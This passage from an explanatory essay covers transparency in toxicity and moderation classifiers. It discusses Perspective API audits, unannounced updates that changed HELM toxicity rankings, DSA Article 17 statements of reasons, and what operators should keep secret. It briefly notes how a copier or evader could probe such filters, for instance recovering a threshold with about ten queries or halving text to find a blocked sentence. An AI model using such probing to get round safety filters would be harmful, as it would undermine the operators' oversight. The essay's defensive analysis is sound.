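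To find the causes, Hartmann and colleagues swapped words such as "gay" or "Muslim" for majority-group terms and compared the scores. They also hid words, singly and in combination, to estimate how much each contributed. Both methods showed that the services rely heavily on the mere mention of a group. The same information would be useful to someone copying a classifier, and a defence that hides scores or limits queries would also have obstructed this research. Even without such a defence, testing individual words on the two slowest services took two weeks of continuous requests.

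Operators can't fill the gap just by publishing their own figures. Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind Perspective API, reports an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99 for the API. In the audit, the API scored 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published, but only 0.70 to 0.83 on the other three.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that operators fear disclosure would help people evade moderation, but cite Perspective API as a counter-example because Jigsaw publishes model descriptions and advice on thresholds. Perspective API shows that an operator can disclose more and still run a widely used service, though the audit didn't measure whether evasion increased. An operator worried about copying could instead give known auditors higher query limits and access to scores, since it is easier to tell auditors from copiers by their identity than by their queries.

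### Changes that users don't hear about

An operator who changes a classifier without notice makes old copies less reliable, but does the same to honest measurements. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used Perspective API to rescore a public set of about 100,000 prompts that other researchers had scored by September 2020. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. (The paper calls this a 49% drop, but the counts give 46%.)

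Researchers had used these toxicity scores to compare language models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the answers of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old, the main toxicity result changed for 13 models and the ranking changed for 24. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, though its answers were the same. The toxicity score of a published method for making models safer also fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months, and the researchers found no announcement explaining the drop.

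One recommendation is that operators number their classifier versions and announce updates, which they can do without revealing any weights. People copying the classifier can use these version numbers to decide when to collect new labels, but they can usually detect an update anyway.

### Giving reasons for a block

European law requires some operators to explain their moderation. Under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the 2022 text from the Council of the EU, a service that hosts users' content must give a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes or demotes a post or suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms. The statement has to include:

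- the facts and circumstances behind the decision;
- whether the service used automated means to detect the content or make the decision;
- the law or contract term it relied on, and why the content violates it;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

Other articles require services to describe their moderation tools, including algorithmic ones, in their terms and conditions. Services must also report indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate at least once a year, though small companies are mostly exempt from this report. Online platforms must have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, so they can't leave an appeal entirely to the classifier.

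These rules fit a social network better than a chatbot. Article 17 covers restrictions on information that the user provided, and it isn't clear that declining to answer a prompt counts as such a restriction.

The required reasons reveal much less than a score would. Article 17 doesn't mention scores, thresholds or the nearest acceptable wording, so a service could comply by naming the rule and saying how the post broke it. That gives a copier the label and a category, which Anthropic's API already returns for most refusals. But the article also requires reasons to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible", and that precision can help a copier. If one sentence in a ten-sentence post triggered the block, pointing it out saves a copier the three or four queries needed to find it by repeatedly halving the text. An honest user gains more from this help because they may not know such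 a search is possible.

The duty doesn't cover deceptive high-volume commercial content, so a spammer can't use it to demand the kind of feedback that Proofpoint accidentally exposed in its email headers.

### Weights, threshold, policy text and logs

What an operator should protect depends on how much of the filter's value rests on secrecy.

| Part | If the filter relies on secrecy | If the operator assumes users will learn it |
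|---|---|---|
| Weights | Keep secret | Publish, or keep secret as an extra layer |
| Threshold | Keep secret | Explain it to customers |
| Policy text | Publish only the categories | Publish all but dangerous details |
| Logs of use | Keep secret | Keep secret |

The two views differ most over the weights. Leaked weights help attackers, and repairing the damage requires retraining the classifier, so an operator who relies on secrecy should keep the weights on a server. An operator who has tested the classifier against people who have the weights can decide whether outside scrutiny is worth more than the protection secrecy still adds.

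The threshold is hardly worth hiding, since someone who already has the scores can find it with about ten queries. Customers of a moderation service also need advice on setting it. On ToxiGen, Perspective API missed three quarters of the hateful texts despite an AUC of 0.83, which suggests that a lower threshold would have caught many of them.

Users need the policy text to know what they may ask and to recognise when the classifier has blocked them by mistake. A weapons policy may have to describe forbidden knowledge in some detail, but the operator can withhold those details and still publish the rule.

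Logs deserve protection under either view. They contain users' private text and show which attacks the operator has noticed. They also come closest to the kind of secret Kerckhoffs's principle allows, because people can't recover them by querying the filter or reading its weights.
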